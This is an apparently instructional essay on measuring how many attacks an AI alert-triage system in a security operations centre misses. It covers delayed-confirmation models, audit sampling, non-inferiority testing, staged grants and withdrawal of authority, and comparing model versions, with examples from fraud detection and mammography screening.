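Online advertisers have to estimate how many people who click on an ad will eventually buy something. Some buy within minutes and others after several days, so a recent click without a purchase may still lead to one. Chapelle's delayed-feedback model (2014) estimates the probability of a purchase and the length of the delay together. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model works.

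For a closed alert, the model needs these quantities:

- *p* is the probability that someone will eventually confirm the alert as an attack.
- λ is the daily rate at which attacks that will be confirmed, but haven't been yet, are confirmed. For a median delay of *m* days, λ = ln 2 / *m*, which is about 0.0057 for a median of 122 days.
- *d* is the number of days between the decision and the confirmation.
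- *e* is the number of days since the decision, for an alert that nobody has confirmed.

An alert that someone confirmed after *d* days has the likelihood *p* · λ · exp(−λ*d*). An alert that nobody has confirmed after *e* days has the likelihood:

1 − *p* + *p* · exp(−λ*e*)

The term 1 − *p* is the chance that nobody will ever confirm the alert. The remaining term is the chance that someone will confirm it but hasn't yet, which shrinks as time passes. A computer searches for the values of *p* and λ that maximize the product of the likelihoods of all the alerts. Both values can vary with details of the alert, such as its type or the machine involved.

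The same formula shows how much a period without confirmation should lower suspicion. Suppose a closed alert starts with a 10% chance of eventual confirmation and is still unconfirmed after 90 days. With a 14-day median, the chance falls to 0.13%. With a 122-day median, it falls only to 6.2%, so three months without confirmation is weak evidence against suspected espionage.

A few confirmations aren't enough to distinguish rare attacks that surface quickly from common ones that surface slowly. Three confirmations in 30 days could mean about four attacks with a median delay of 14 days or 19 with a median delay of 122 days. The confirmation dates provide only weak evidence, because on average two of the three would fall in the first 15 days if attacks surfaced quickly, and 1.6 if they surfaced slowly. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires many more cases or outside information about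 delays.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays are often periodic and don't follow an exponential curve. A SOC that searches for intruders every quarter will find a cluster of old misses four times a year. Their version replaces exp(−λ*e*) with a flexible survival curve, *s*(*e*), the probability that a case that will eventually be confirmed is still unconfirmed after *e* days. The fitting procedure estimates the chance that each unconfirmed case will be confirmed later, uses those chances to improve the curve, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Yoshikawa and Imai report better predictions than the exponential version on real advertising data, but a flexible curve needs many confirmed cases, which few SOCs have.

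The comparison with advertising doesn't hold for alerts that nobody ever confirms as attacks. An advertiser can treat a customer who never buys anything as a true negative, but an unconfirmed alert may be an attack that nobody discovered. So *p* measures how many alerts the SOC will eventually recognise as attacks, which may be fewer than the number that are real attacks.

Advertisers also have more reason to hurry. Ktena and colleagues worked at Twitter, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model that predicted clicks could do a lot of damage. Twitter therefore trained on new ads at once, labelled them as not clicked, and corrected the label if a click arrived. Ktena and colleagues compared ways to allow for these temporary labels. Chapelle's method did best with a simple model on public data, but all three methods they proposed did better than his with a neural network on Twitter's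 data. A triage system that learns continuously from outcomes must also either train on temporary labels or wait for the outcomes, but its evaluator can usually wait.

### Counting unresolved cases provisionally

A dashboard that reports performance every day needs some way to handle alerts whose true status is still unknown. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, start by marking which outcomes an evaluator can see. Their observation mask for case *k* at time *t* is:

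O(*k*, *t*) = 1 if *k* + Δ ≤ *t* and *A* = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here *k* is also the time of the decision, Δ is the delay before the outcome arrives, and *A* is 1 if the outcome ever arrives and 0 otherwise. An escalated alert normally has *A* = 1 and a short delay, because an analyst investigates it. A closed alert has *A* = 0 unless an audit or a later incident reveals the outcome. The mask therefore distinguishes late outcomes from those that will never arrive.

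Evaluators usually score only the cases with a mask of 1. Prati and de Faria count the others provisionally, using the model's estimate of the probability that each is positive. If the system closes an alert with an estimated 2% chance of being an attack, the evaluator adds 0.02 to the missed attacks and 0.98 to the correct closures. If someone later confirms an attack, the evaluator removes both fractions and adds one missed attack. The evaluator needs to save the original fractions because the model's estimate for the same alert may have changed by then.

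These interim estimates work only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 alerts with an estimate of 2% are real attacks. Prati and de Faria used 284,807 card payments to simulate a bank that always learned the truth about payments it approved but checked only a tenth of those it flagged as fraud. When they used the model's uncalibrated scores for the unchecked payments, they estimated an F1 score of 0.947, but the true score was 0.012. The estimate was too high because the model gave the flagged payments high fraud scores, which were then treated as evidence of fraud. After they calibrated the scores against known outcomes, the estimate fell to 0.011.

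They repeated the test 15 times and added delays. Scoring only the payments with known outcomes understated sensitivity by about 42 percentage points. Calibrated interim estimates reduced the error to one point without delays, but only to about 14 points with them. Weighting the randomly checked payments by the inverse of their chance of selection brought the average error below one point in every version. A SOC would use the same weighting for an audit sample, and here it was more reliable than estimating the missing outcomes.

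The correction works especially poorly when the delay depends on the true status. In one simulated run, Prati and de Faria confirmed positive cases after 60 steps and negative ones after five. Sensitivity was 0.859 on the confirmed cases but 0.711 on all of them. Sensitivity is calculated from positive cases alone, so the earlier arrival of negatives, which they give as the reason, can't fully explain the gap. Chance in a single run may also have contributed. In 200 runs of a related simulation with similar delays, sensitivity on the confirmed cases was almost exactly right on average, while the interim estimates overstated it by 5.5 points.

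The interim estimates helped more when many outcomes never arrived. In that version, the confirmed cases understated sensitivity by 44 points and the interim estimates overstated it by 9. The correction was incomplete because the model calibrated its estimates on outcomes that had already arrived, which included too few of the slower positive cases.

For closed alerts in a SOC, the imbalance is reversed and much more extreme. Someone may eventually confirm an attack, but almost nobody confirms that a closed alert was harmless. If the evaluator calibrated the estimates only on closed alerts with confirmed outcomes, nearly all the examples would be attacks, and every closed alert would look dangerous. Counting all the alerts without confirmed outcomes as harmless would create the opposite error. A random audit avoids both errors because it produces confirmed harmless alerts as well as attacks.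 Prati and de Faria similarly note that their own method can't be validated for a group of cases if nobody ever checks any of them.

If a dashboard shows only the past 30 days of decisions and most missed attacks take months to surface, its figure for missed attacks will consist almost entirely of the model's own estimates. Prati and de Faria tested this with outcomes that took about 150 steps to arrive and a window of 100 steps. The average error in sensitivity was under one point, but only because their estimates were well calibrated. A SOC should show how much of each figure comes from confirmed outcomes.

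### Quick and slow feedback in fraud detection

Banks get evidence about card fraud sooner when software flags a payment, because an investigator can call the customer and often settle the matter that day. If the software passes a fraudulent payment, the bank may not learn about it until the customer notices and disputes it. Prati and de Faria note that confirming such fraud can take weeks, and that some of it is never confirmed.

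The quick feedback covers only payments that looked suspicious, so it has verification bias. If the bank calculates the software's sensitivity from the outcomes it has after a week, the figure will be close to 100%, then fall as customers' complaints arrive.

A triage system that made live decisions would produce the same pattern. In the running example, the SOC could investigate the system's 100 escalations within a few days, find that 45 were attacks, and report a positive predictive value of 45% with some confidence. Sensitivity takes much longer to establish, so a sensible monthly report would give the positive predictive value for last month's decisions and the sensitivity for a much older batch, with the dates of both.

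Fraud is easier to discover after the fact than an intrusion, because customers receive a list of their payments and have a financial reason to check it. Employees don't normally receive a list of activity on their accounts. A SOC could do a similar check on a small scale by asking employees about a random sample of closed login alerts, for example whether they signed in from Lisbon at 09:14 that morning. It should ask through a separate channel, since an intruder with access to the employee's email could answer. Employees may also say yes without thinking, so a "yes" is only weak evidence that the login was harmless.

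### Early signs and how they mislead

Before a SOC has proof that it wrongly closed an alert, it can watch for signs of the error. These signs appear quickly, but each can have causes other than a missed attack.

Further alerts on the same machine are the easiest sign to collect. They can be misleading because some machines set off alerts constantly, and an intruder can move to a different machine. Someone may also add an exclusion after the first closure that prevents repeat alerts. Counting only later alerts of a different type, and following user accounts as well as machines, would remove some of these errors.

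Even an improved count can be a poor measure of performance. Suppose that 60% of missed attacks and 5% of harmless closures are followed by a different type of alert within two weeks. Among the 9,850 alerts that both the analysts and the system closed, about 504 would have such a follow-up, and 12 of those would be attacks. If the number of missed attacks doubled from 20 to 40, the count would rise only from about 504 to 515. Chance alone would move the count by about 22 in either direction, so nobody would notice the change. Follow-up alerts are still useful for choosing which closures to audit, because attacks are 12 times as common among the 504 as among all 9,850.

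Threat intelligence can expose a miss when researchers later report that a file or address from a closed alert was malicious. A SOC can automate these checks by looking up the files and addresses again after 30 and 90 days. An address can change hands, however, so a report from June may have nothing to do with an alert from March. Intelligence is also weakest for some of the most serious intrusions. According to Mandiant, attackers who stay hidden for more than a year often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware, so there is no malicious file to look up. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit software flaws an average of seven days before a fix is available, so useful reports may arrive well after the triage decision. If the rate of later matches falls, the system may have improved, or attackers may have switched to methods that produce fewer matches.

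Red-team exercises, in which testers attack their own organisation, and other staged attacks avoid the wait for the truth. Red-team exercises measure sensitivity only to the techniques the testers chose. If the SOC tunes its system and repeats an exercise, the result may improve without the system getting better at catching other attacks. Analysts who know an exercise is under way may also be more alert than usual. Mandiant recommends testing how long defenders take to detect and respond to techniques such as misuse of legitimate tools, attacks on network equipment and deceptive phone calls.

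An exercise can also help a SOC estimate its own verification delay. If the system closes the testers' first alert, they can continue the attack at a low level, without doing damage, and record how many days pass before anyone notices. The exercise should end on a fixed date, and any attack still unnoticed by then counts as unconfirmed after the number of days since the system closed the alert, as in the delayed-feedback model. Testers may be easier or harder to notice than real intruders, but this delay starts from a triage mistake, unlike Mandiant's dwell times.

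The evaluator can check each proxy when a batch of decisions reaches the end of its maturity window. If later alerts or intelligence matches rose in batches that turned out to contain more missed attacks, the proxy deserves some trust, although this takes a long time to establish because attacks are rare. Until then, a sudden change in a proxy is a reason to investigate more of that week's closed alerts. The evaluator should not change the sensitivity estimate until those investigations are complete.

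## Granting, limiting and withdrawing live authority

A SOC that has replayed old cases, run the system silently and audited some closures will still have only a range for how many attacks the system misses. Someone has to decide whether that range is acceptable for letting the system close alerts without a person checking first. The SOC can decide this separately for each type of alert, which makes a mistake easier to limit and reverse.

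### Writing the decision down first

The SOC should set its conditions for granting, limiting or withdrawing live authority before anyone sees the results, because a team that has worked on a system for a year can find a reason to accept almost any score.

Each grant of authority should cover one type of alert and one action. The limits on closing alerts should be at least as strict as those on containing threats, by disabling an account or cutting a machine off from the network, because nobody calls the help desk about a wrongly closed alert, as people soon do when a mistaken containment stops them from working.

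A written decision might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Alert type | Failed logins to accounts that require a second factor |
| Permitted action | Close the alert, but not disable the account |
| Tolerable extra misses | Sensitivity no more than 5 percentage points below the analysts' |
| Evidence required | A comparison on confirmed attacks and a random audit of closures |
| Who signs | The head of incident response |
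| Who can suspend it | Any shift leader, without asking |
| When it expires | After six months, or when the model changes |

The person who signs should be the one who answers for missed attacks, not the project leader or the vendor. For banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, similarly calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

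A SOC can borrow these ideas but can't cite them as a standard for an LLM agent. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from another US bank regulator, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

The decision also needs an owner who will still be there in a year. In *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026) warn that project teams dissolve when a study ends, leaving "orphaned models" that nobody maintains.

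### Testing whether the system is nearly as good as the analysts

In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, the SOC knows of 55 attacks. The analysts caught 10 that the system missed, and the system caught five that the analysts missed. Chance could easily produce that gap, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference. That result wouldn't show that the system performs as well as the analysts, because a test this small could also miss a large difference.

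A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest shortfall the SOC could accept, and assumes that the system falls short by at least that much. The system passes only if the data make this assumption implausible. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the calculation for the 55 attacks is:

1. The difference in sensitivity is (5 − 10) / 55, or −9.1 points.
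2. The standard error is √(15 − 5²/55) / 55, or 6.9 points.
3. The lower 95% limit, with all the error on one side, is −9.1 − 1.645 × 6.9, or about −20 points.

The system fails because it could be 20 points worse than the analysts. It would have failed even if the two had tied in the test, because it could still have been about 12 points worse.

The number of confirmed attacks needed, if the system and the analysts are truly equal, is approximately:

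*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × ψ / δ²

Here δ is the margin, 0.05, and ψ is the share of attacks that only one side catches, which is 15/55, or 27%. With 1.645, a system that is exactly 5 points worse has at most a 5% chance of passing, and with 0.842, an equally good system has an 80% chance. The result is about 675 attacks, which would take the SOC about 123,000 alerts to collect at 55 known attacks per 10,000 alerts.

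Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Margin | True difference | Attacks that only one side catches | Attacks needed | Alerts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | None | 27% | 675 | 123,000 |
| 10 points | None | 27% | 169 | 31,000 |
| 5 points | System 2 points worse | 27% | 1,871 | 340,000 |
| 5 points | None | 10% | 248 | 45,000 |

The evaluator can't know in advance how often the system and the analysts will disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* covers revising the sample size during a study. In a SOC, someone could count the disagreements on confirmed attacks partway through and update the target sample size without looking at whether the system or the analysts had done better.

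The 675 attacks should be separate intrusions, not alerts. NCSA recorded 11 true attacks in about five years, so at that rate it would take about three centuries to record 675.

Some medical trials of this kind are much smaller. *Is a Single Nephrographic Phase Computed Tomography Sufficient for Detecting Urothelial Carcinoma* compares a simpler scan with the standard one, with a planned minimum of 200 to 229 patients and a 7.5-point margin. The researchers expected the scans to disagree on only 5–10% of patients. They also compared overall accuracy, which includes every patient, ill or not. A SOC can't use accuracy this way, because in the running example a system that closed everything would be as accurate as the analysts.

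With few attacks, the usual calculation is also too lenient. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, examined medical tests with 5-point margins on both measures. With 50 ill and 50 healthy people, the usual method wrongly passed a test 8.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 20 of each, it did so 12.9% of the time. An exact method they recommend kept the error rate just under 5%.

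A SOC could use their exact method but should test each measure at a 5% error rate. They allow each measure about 22%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05, so a system with excellent specificity and a sensitivity 5 points too low would pass about 22% of the time.

Passing the test shows only that the system is nearly as good as the analysts, who miss a third of the attacks in the running example. The SOC therefore also needs to set a minimum sensitivity and estimate the system's sensitivity from an audit of closed alerts.

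### What a small team can do

A small team can pool its results with other organisations that use the same system. If each had as many attacks as NCSA, about 300 organisations would collect 675 attacks in a year. Only a large security provider or an industry group could arrange that. The pooled result would be an average, and the system could do much worse at a member with poor logs, so each organisation should still test it on its own data.

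Staged attacks are quicker. Analysts also have to triage them, without knowing which alerts are staged, so that the system's decisions can be compared with theirs. At 12 alerts an hour, 675 staged alerts would take 56 hours to triage, and spread over a year they would come to about 13 a week. The attacks need to be varied, because a system that misses one version of an attack will probably miss similar ones.

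The team can also limit the system to alerts where a miss would do little harm and be easy to correct. To find them, it can review past intrusions and check, for each alert type, whether the SOC would still have caught the intruder in time if the system had closed every alert of that type. Alert types that have often been the only sign of an intrusion should stay with the analysts. This check covers only discovered intrusions, so it is weaker than a measured sensitivity, but a team with five past incidents can do it in an afternoon.

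### Weighing saved hours against missed attacks

For a single alert, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* gives a simple cost rule. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. Closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false escalation. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

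*p* ≥ cost of a false escalation / (cost of a false escalation + cost of a missed attack)

The paper assumes that a missed attack costs 10 times as much as a false escalation, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. If an investigation takes half an hour and an analyst costs $50 an hour, a false escalation costs $25, so a missed attack would cost only $250 under this assumption. At $10,000 per missed attack, the threshold would be 0.25%, and at $100,000 it would be 0.025%.

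The paper adds a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the 9.1% threshold. It defines uncertain alerts as those with a probability between 45% and 55%. All of these are far above the threshold, so the rule never changes a decision.

The same reasoning applies to the system as a whole. In the running example, the system closes 9,900 of the 10,000 alerts, which saves analysts 825 hours of triage. Fully investigating a random 5% of the closed alerts uses about 248 of those hours. The remaining 577 hours are worth about $29,000 at $50 an hour, before subtracting the cost of the software.

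The system also misses 30 attacks, five more than the analysts' 25. It breaks even if each extra miss costs about $5,800. But the difference comes from only 15 disagreements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about three fewer misses to 13 more.

| Assumed cost of a miss | 3 fewer misses | 5 extra misses | 13 extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +$32,000 | +$24,000 | +$16,000 |
| $10,000 | +$59,000 | −$21,000 | −$101,000 |
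| $100,000 | +$329,000 | −$471,000 | −$1,271,000 |

If misses are cheap, the system pays for itself throughout that range. If they cost $10,000 or more, whether it pays for itself depends on a difference the SOC hasn't measured well enough, and saving a few more hours won't resolve that uncertainty.

The cost of a miss varies. Closing one of 50 alerts about the same intruder may cost nothing, while closing the only one could lead to ransomware across the company. The SOC should do the calculation for each type of alert, using a low and a high estimate of the cost of a miss. If the system loses money at a cost that managers consider realistic, they can leave that type of alert to the analysts.

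### Four stages of authority

| Stage | What happens when the system judges an alert harmless | What the SOC needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | An analyst sees the verdict and decides | Acceptable results on staged attacks and on alerts where analysts couldn't see the verdict |
| Delayed closure | The system closes the alert after three days unless new evidence arrives | A random audit of the waiting alerts that meets the written limit |
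| Closure with random review | The system closes the alert at once, but analysts review a random 5% | Six months of reviews within the limit |
| Wider authority | The system closes more types of alert and may contain some threats | The same evidence for each new type and action |

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, a guide to the company's own product, recommends a similar path. Automatic closing is off by default. A team first has the system add notes and tags to alerts from a few well-understood detection rules, and compares the system's verdicts with the analysts' decisions. The team then turns on automatic closing for one rule at a time, and only for alerts that the system classifies as false positives with high confidence. Elastic also advises monitoring wrongly closed attacks more closely than reductions in the queue.

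That is sensible advice, but Elastic doesn't explain how to find the wrongly closed attacks. The SOC also needs to set the confidence threshold carefully. If a missed attack costs $10,000 and an investigation costs $25, closing an alert makes sense only when the chance that it is harmless exceeds 99.75%. A threshold of 97% would be too low. In the running example, 99.25% of alerts are harmless, so an alert with 97% confidence would be more suspicious than average. The SOC should also check that the system's confidence is calibrated.

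Delayed closure helps with fast attacks but does little for slow ones. The NCSA intruder set off more than a thousand alerts within hours, and any of them could have reversed an earlier closure. If missed attacks take a median of 14 days to be discovered, about 14% will be discovered within three days. With a median of 122 days, under 2% will be.

### Champion–challenger trials

Lenders often test a new scorecard by letting it make real decisions for some customers. In a champion–challenger trial, the current method (the champion) handles most cases and the new one (the challenger) handles the rest. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* gives the example of assigning 10% of customers to each test.

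The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a US regulator's manual for examining credit card lenders, describes the method but doesn't say that lenders should choose the challenger's customers at random. GDS Link, which sells lending software, first replays past applications through the new rules, then uses a random number generator to make the choice. Random choice matters because a lender that gave the challenger its safest customers could mistake their good repayment for a better scorecard.

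With random assignment, any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance comes from the new method. That difference includes the method's effects on how analysts work, which a silent run can't show.

A SOC should randomly assign whole machines or customers, not single alerts, so that the two methods don't each handle part of the same intrusion. It should also investigate the same share of closed alerts in each group. Otherwise, the group with fewer investigations will show fewer missed attacks and look safer.

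The drawback of a champion–challenger trial is the large sample it needs. Analysts in the running example catch 67% of attacks, so a system 5 percentage points worse would catch 92.5% as many as they do. To rule out a shortfall that large, with the same error rate and power as before, each group would have to find about 2,000 attacks, which would take about 400,000 alerts per group. Comparing the analysts and the system on the same alerts takes far fewer, because attacks that both catch add no random variation to the difference between them. A champion–challenger trial in a SOC is therefore better suited to measuring workload, response times and performance on staged attacks.

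Breast screening has enough cases for both designs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced reading work by 44%. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and the radiologists read the same mammograms. One radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), which was enough to show non-inferiority.

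MASAI also shows how to check safety before the slow outcomes arrive. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference wasn't quite statistically significant, but it was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen. The rate of interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear, was 12% lower in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial had set out only to show that AI was no worse. Radiologists still took part in the AI-supported reading, so MASAI is evidence for a system that assists analysts, not for one that closes alerts alone.

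Another design randomises only the disagreements. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a fertility study in which women had two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. If the results differed, the researchers chose at random which one would guide treatment, then compared how many women in each group had a pregnancy that led to a live birth. In the running example, this design would involve only 100 alerts. It would be a poor way to decide whether to close an alert, because investigating all 100 would reveal more and wouldn't risk ignoring an attack. It could help with containment, where an investigation can't show whether disabling an account at once leads to a better outcome than waiting for an analyst.

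### Keeping evidence after go-live

Once the system closes alerts by itself, analysts stop recording decisions about them. The SOC can no longer calculate how often the system and analysts agree on those alerts, and future versions of the system have no new human decisions to learn from.

The random 5% in the third stage prevents this, provided analysts receive those alerts mixed with ordinary ones and can't see the system's verdict. Analysts should first triage each sampled alert as usual, so that their decisions can still be compared with the system's. They should then investigate it fully, whatever they decided, to establish its true status.

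Hospitals have begun similar checks, although *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how clinical AI performs after development, found only 18 studies to include. In one, by Thomas and colleagues (2023), consultants gave cases a second reading after the software had assessed them. The team also tracked returning patients, looked for the causes of errors and compared software versions. Just as the team tracked returning patients, a SOC can check whether a later incident involves a machine with a recently closed alert.

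El Arab and colleagues describe research showing that a successful model can also appear to get worse when staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcome it predicted. For example, a SOC might count an alert as a true attack only if the intruder compromised a machine. If analysts block the intruder first because the system escalated the alert, the SOC will record only an attempted attack, and the system's positive predictive value will fall. The reviewer should therefore record both what happened and what would probably have happened if nobody had intervened.

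### When to withdraw authority

In the running example, the system misses 30 attacks among 9,900 closures. If that is one month's volume and the SOC reviews 5% of the closures, it can expect to find 1.5 missed attacks a month. It could suspend the system whenever it finds five or more in a month, which would happen in about 2% of months even if the miss rate had not changed. But if the number of misses doubled, the SOC would find that many in only about 18% of months.

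Six months of reviews work much better. The SOC would expect to find nine missed attacks in that time, and could suspend the system at 15. The count would reach 15 about 4% of the time if the miss rate had not changed, and 79% of the time if it had doubled. Six months is a long time to leave a failing system in charge, so the SOC also needs earlier warning signs.

| What happens | What the SOC does |
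|---|---|
| The system closes a staged attack that it used to escalate | Suspends closing for that type of alert the same day |
| The share of alerts it closes moves outside the range seen in the silent run | Sends new alerts to analysts until someone finds the cause |
| Random reviews find five missed attacks in a month, or 15 in six months | Suspends closing for the affected types |
| Investigators trace an intrusion to a closed alert | Suspends closing for that type and reopens similar closures |
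| Nobody does the random reviews for two weeks | Suspends all automatic closing |
| The vendor changes the model | Returns to recommendation only until the new version passes |

The shift leader should be able to act on any of these without a meeting. Withdrawal can be partial. The FDIC describes lenders that have a person review each application whose score falls within a set band around the cut-off. A SOC can similarly send borderline alerts to analysts and let the system keep closing the clearest ones, though this won't help if the system's worst mistakes are on alerts it classifies with high confidence.

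When an incident discovered late shows that the system wrongly closed an alert, the system has probably made the same mistake elsewhere. The SOC should search its other closed alerts for the same addresses, files and accounts, and then for alerts that the system closed for the same stated reason. It should reopen all the alerts that match closely, and a random sample of the other closed alerts from that detection rule. If the rule has 6,000 closed alerts and a full investigation of 300 random ones finds no attacks, fewer than about 1% of the 6,000 are likely to be attacks, but that could still mean up to 60 missed attacks.

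The team should also correct the original verdict in the case history at once, so that a system that looks up past cases doesn't repeat the mistake.

A SOC can limit or withdraw the system's authority only if analysts can take over the alerts. At five minutes each, triaging 10,000 alerts a month takes 833 hours, or between five and six people working 150 hours each. A SOC that has moved those people to other jobs may be unable to suspend the system, however bad its results are. It should keep enough trained staff, or a contract with an outside team, to cover at least the most dangerous types of alert.

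### Replacing the model

A vendor that hosts a model may change or retire it within months. Missed attacks can take longer than that to surface, so a SOC may not learn how well a model performed until the model is gone.

Much of what the SOC has learned still applies when a new version of the model replaces the old one. The base rate, the analysts' own sensitivity and the usual delay before a miss is discovered don't depend on the model, though they can change for other reasons. The SOC can also reuse its stored cases, especially attacks that the old version missed. But it has to measure the new version's sensitivity, the share of alerts it escalates and the meaning of its confidence scores, because the earlier measurements apply only to the old version.

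*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for Transpara, commercial software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The researchers ran two versions on 117,709 stored screening examinations from Norway. The examinations were from 2009 to 2018, so the researchers already knew which women had developed interval cancers.

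| Examinations given the highest score | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 11,963 (10.2%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| 737 cancers that radiologists found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but not to more of the interval cancers, which appeared after a clear result or a false alarm. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case no version could have caught them. Still, a SOC that tested a new model only on attacks its analysts had escalated could see a similar improvement and wrongly conclude that the model would also catch more of the attacks they had missed.

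The two versions gave the top score to nearly the same number of interval cancers, but the newer one raised 23 to that score and lowered 24 from it. Of the cancers found at screening, 11 lost the top score, including three that both radiologists had rated at least moderately suspicious. An evaluator of security triage should therefore compare versions case by case and look closely at every attack that the old version escalated and the new one closed.

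Larsen and colleagues published their results in January 2026, 13 months after the newer version became available for clinical use. A SOC can do the comparison much sooner if its cases are ready when the vendor announces a change:

1. For each case, keep the evidence as it stood at the time of the alert, but update the true status whenever investigators learn more.
2. Run the new version on the same cases several times and compare its verdicts with the old version's stored ones.
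3. Adjust the threshold so that both versions escalate the same number of alerts, and compare again.
4. Run the new version silently for a few weeks to check data feeds and workload, then let it start again at the second stage.

Replaying old cases is harder with an LLM agent than with mammograms. Both versions of Transpara examined the same images, but a new agent may search for records that the old one never requested. If the SOC saved only what the old agent found, the new agent's searches may return nothing, and it may dismiss an attack that it would have caught live. The SOC should save all the logs from around each alert, at least for confirmed attacks and a random sample of other cases. It should also stop testing on cases that could have been in the new model's training data.

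Comparing the new version's verdicts with the old one's during the silent run gives a warning before the true outcomes arrive. The FDIC calls this kind of comparison benchmarking and notes that a difference doesn't necessarily mean the new model is wrong. It also tells examiners to look closely at banks that trust a vendor's model merely because others in the industry accept it.

El Arab and colleagues found little evidence about how hospitals retire their models, so a SOC has few examples to follow. It can ask for a contract that fixes the model version, gives several months' notice of retirement and keeps both versions available during the change. If the old version disappears before the new one has passed testing, the alerts it handled should go back to the analysts.
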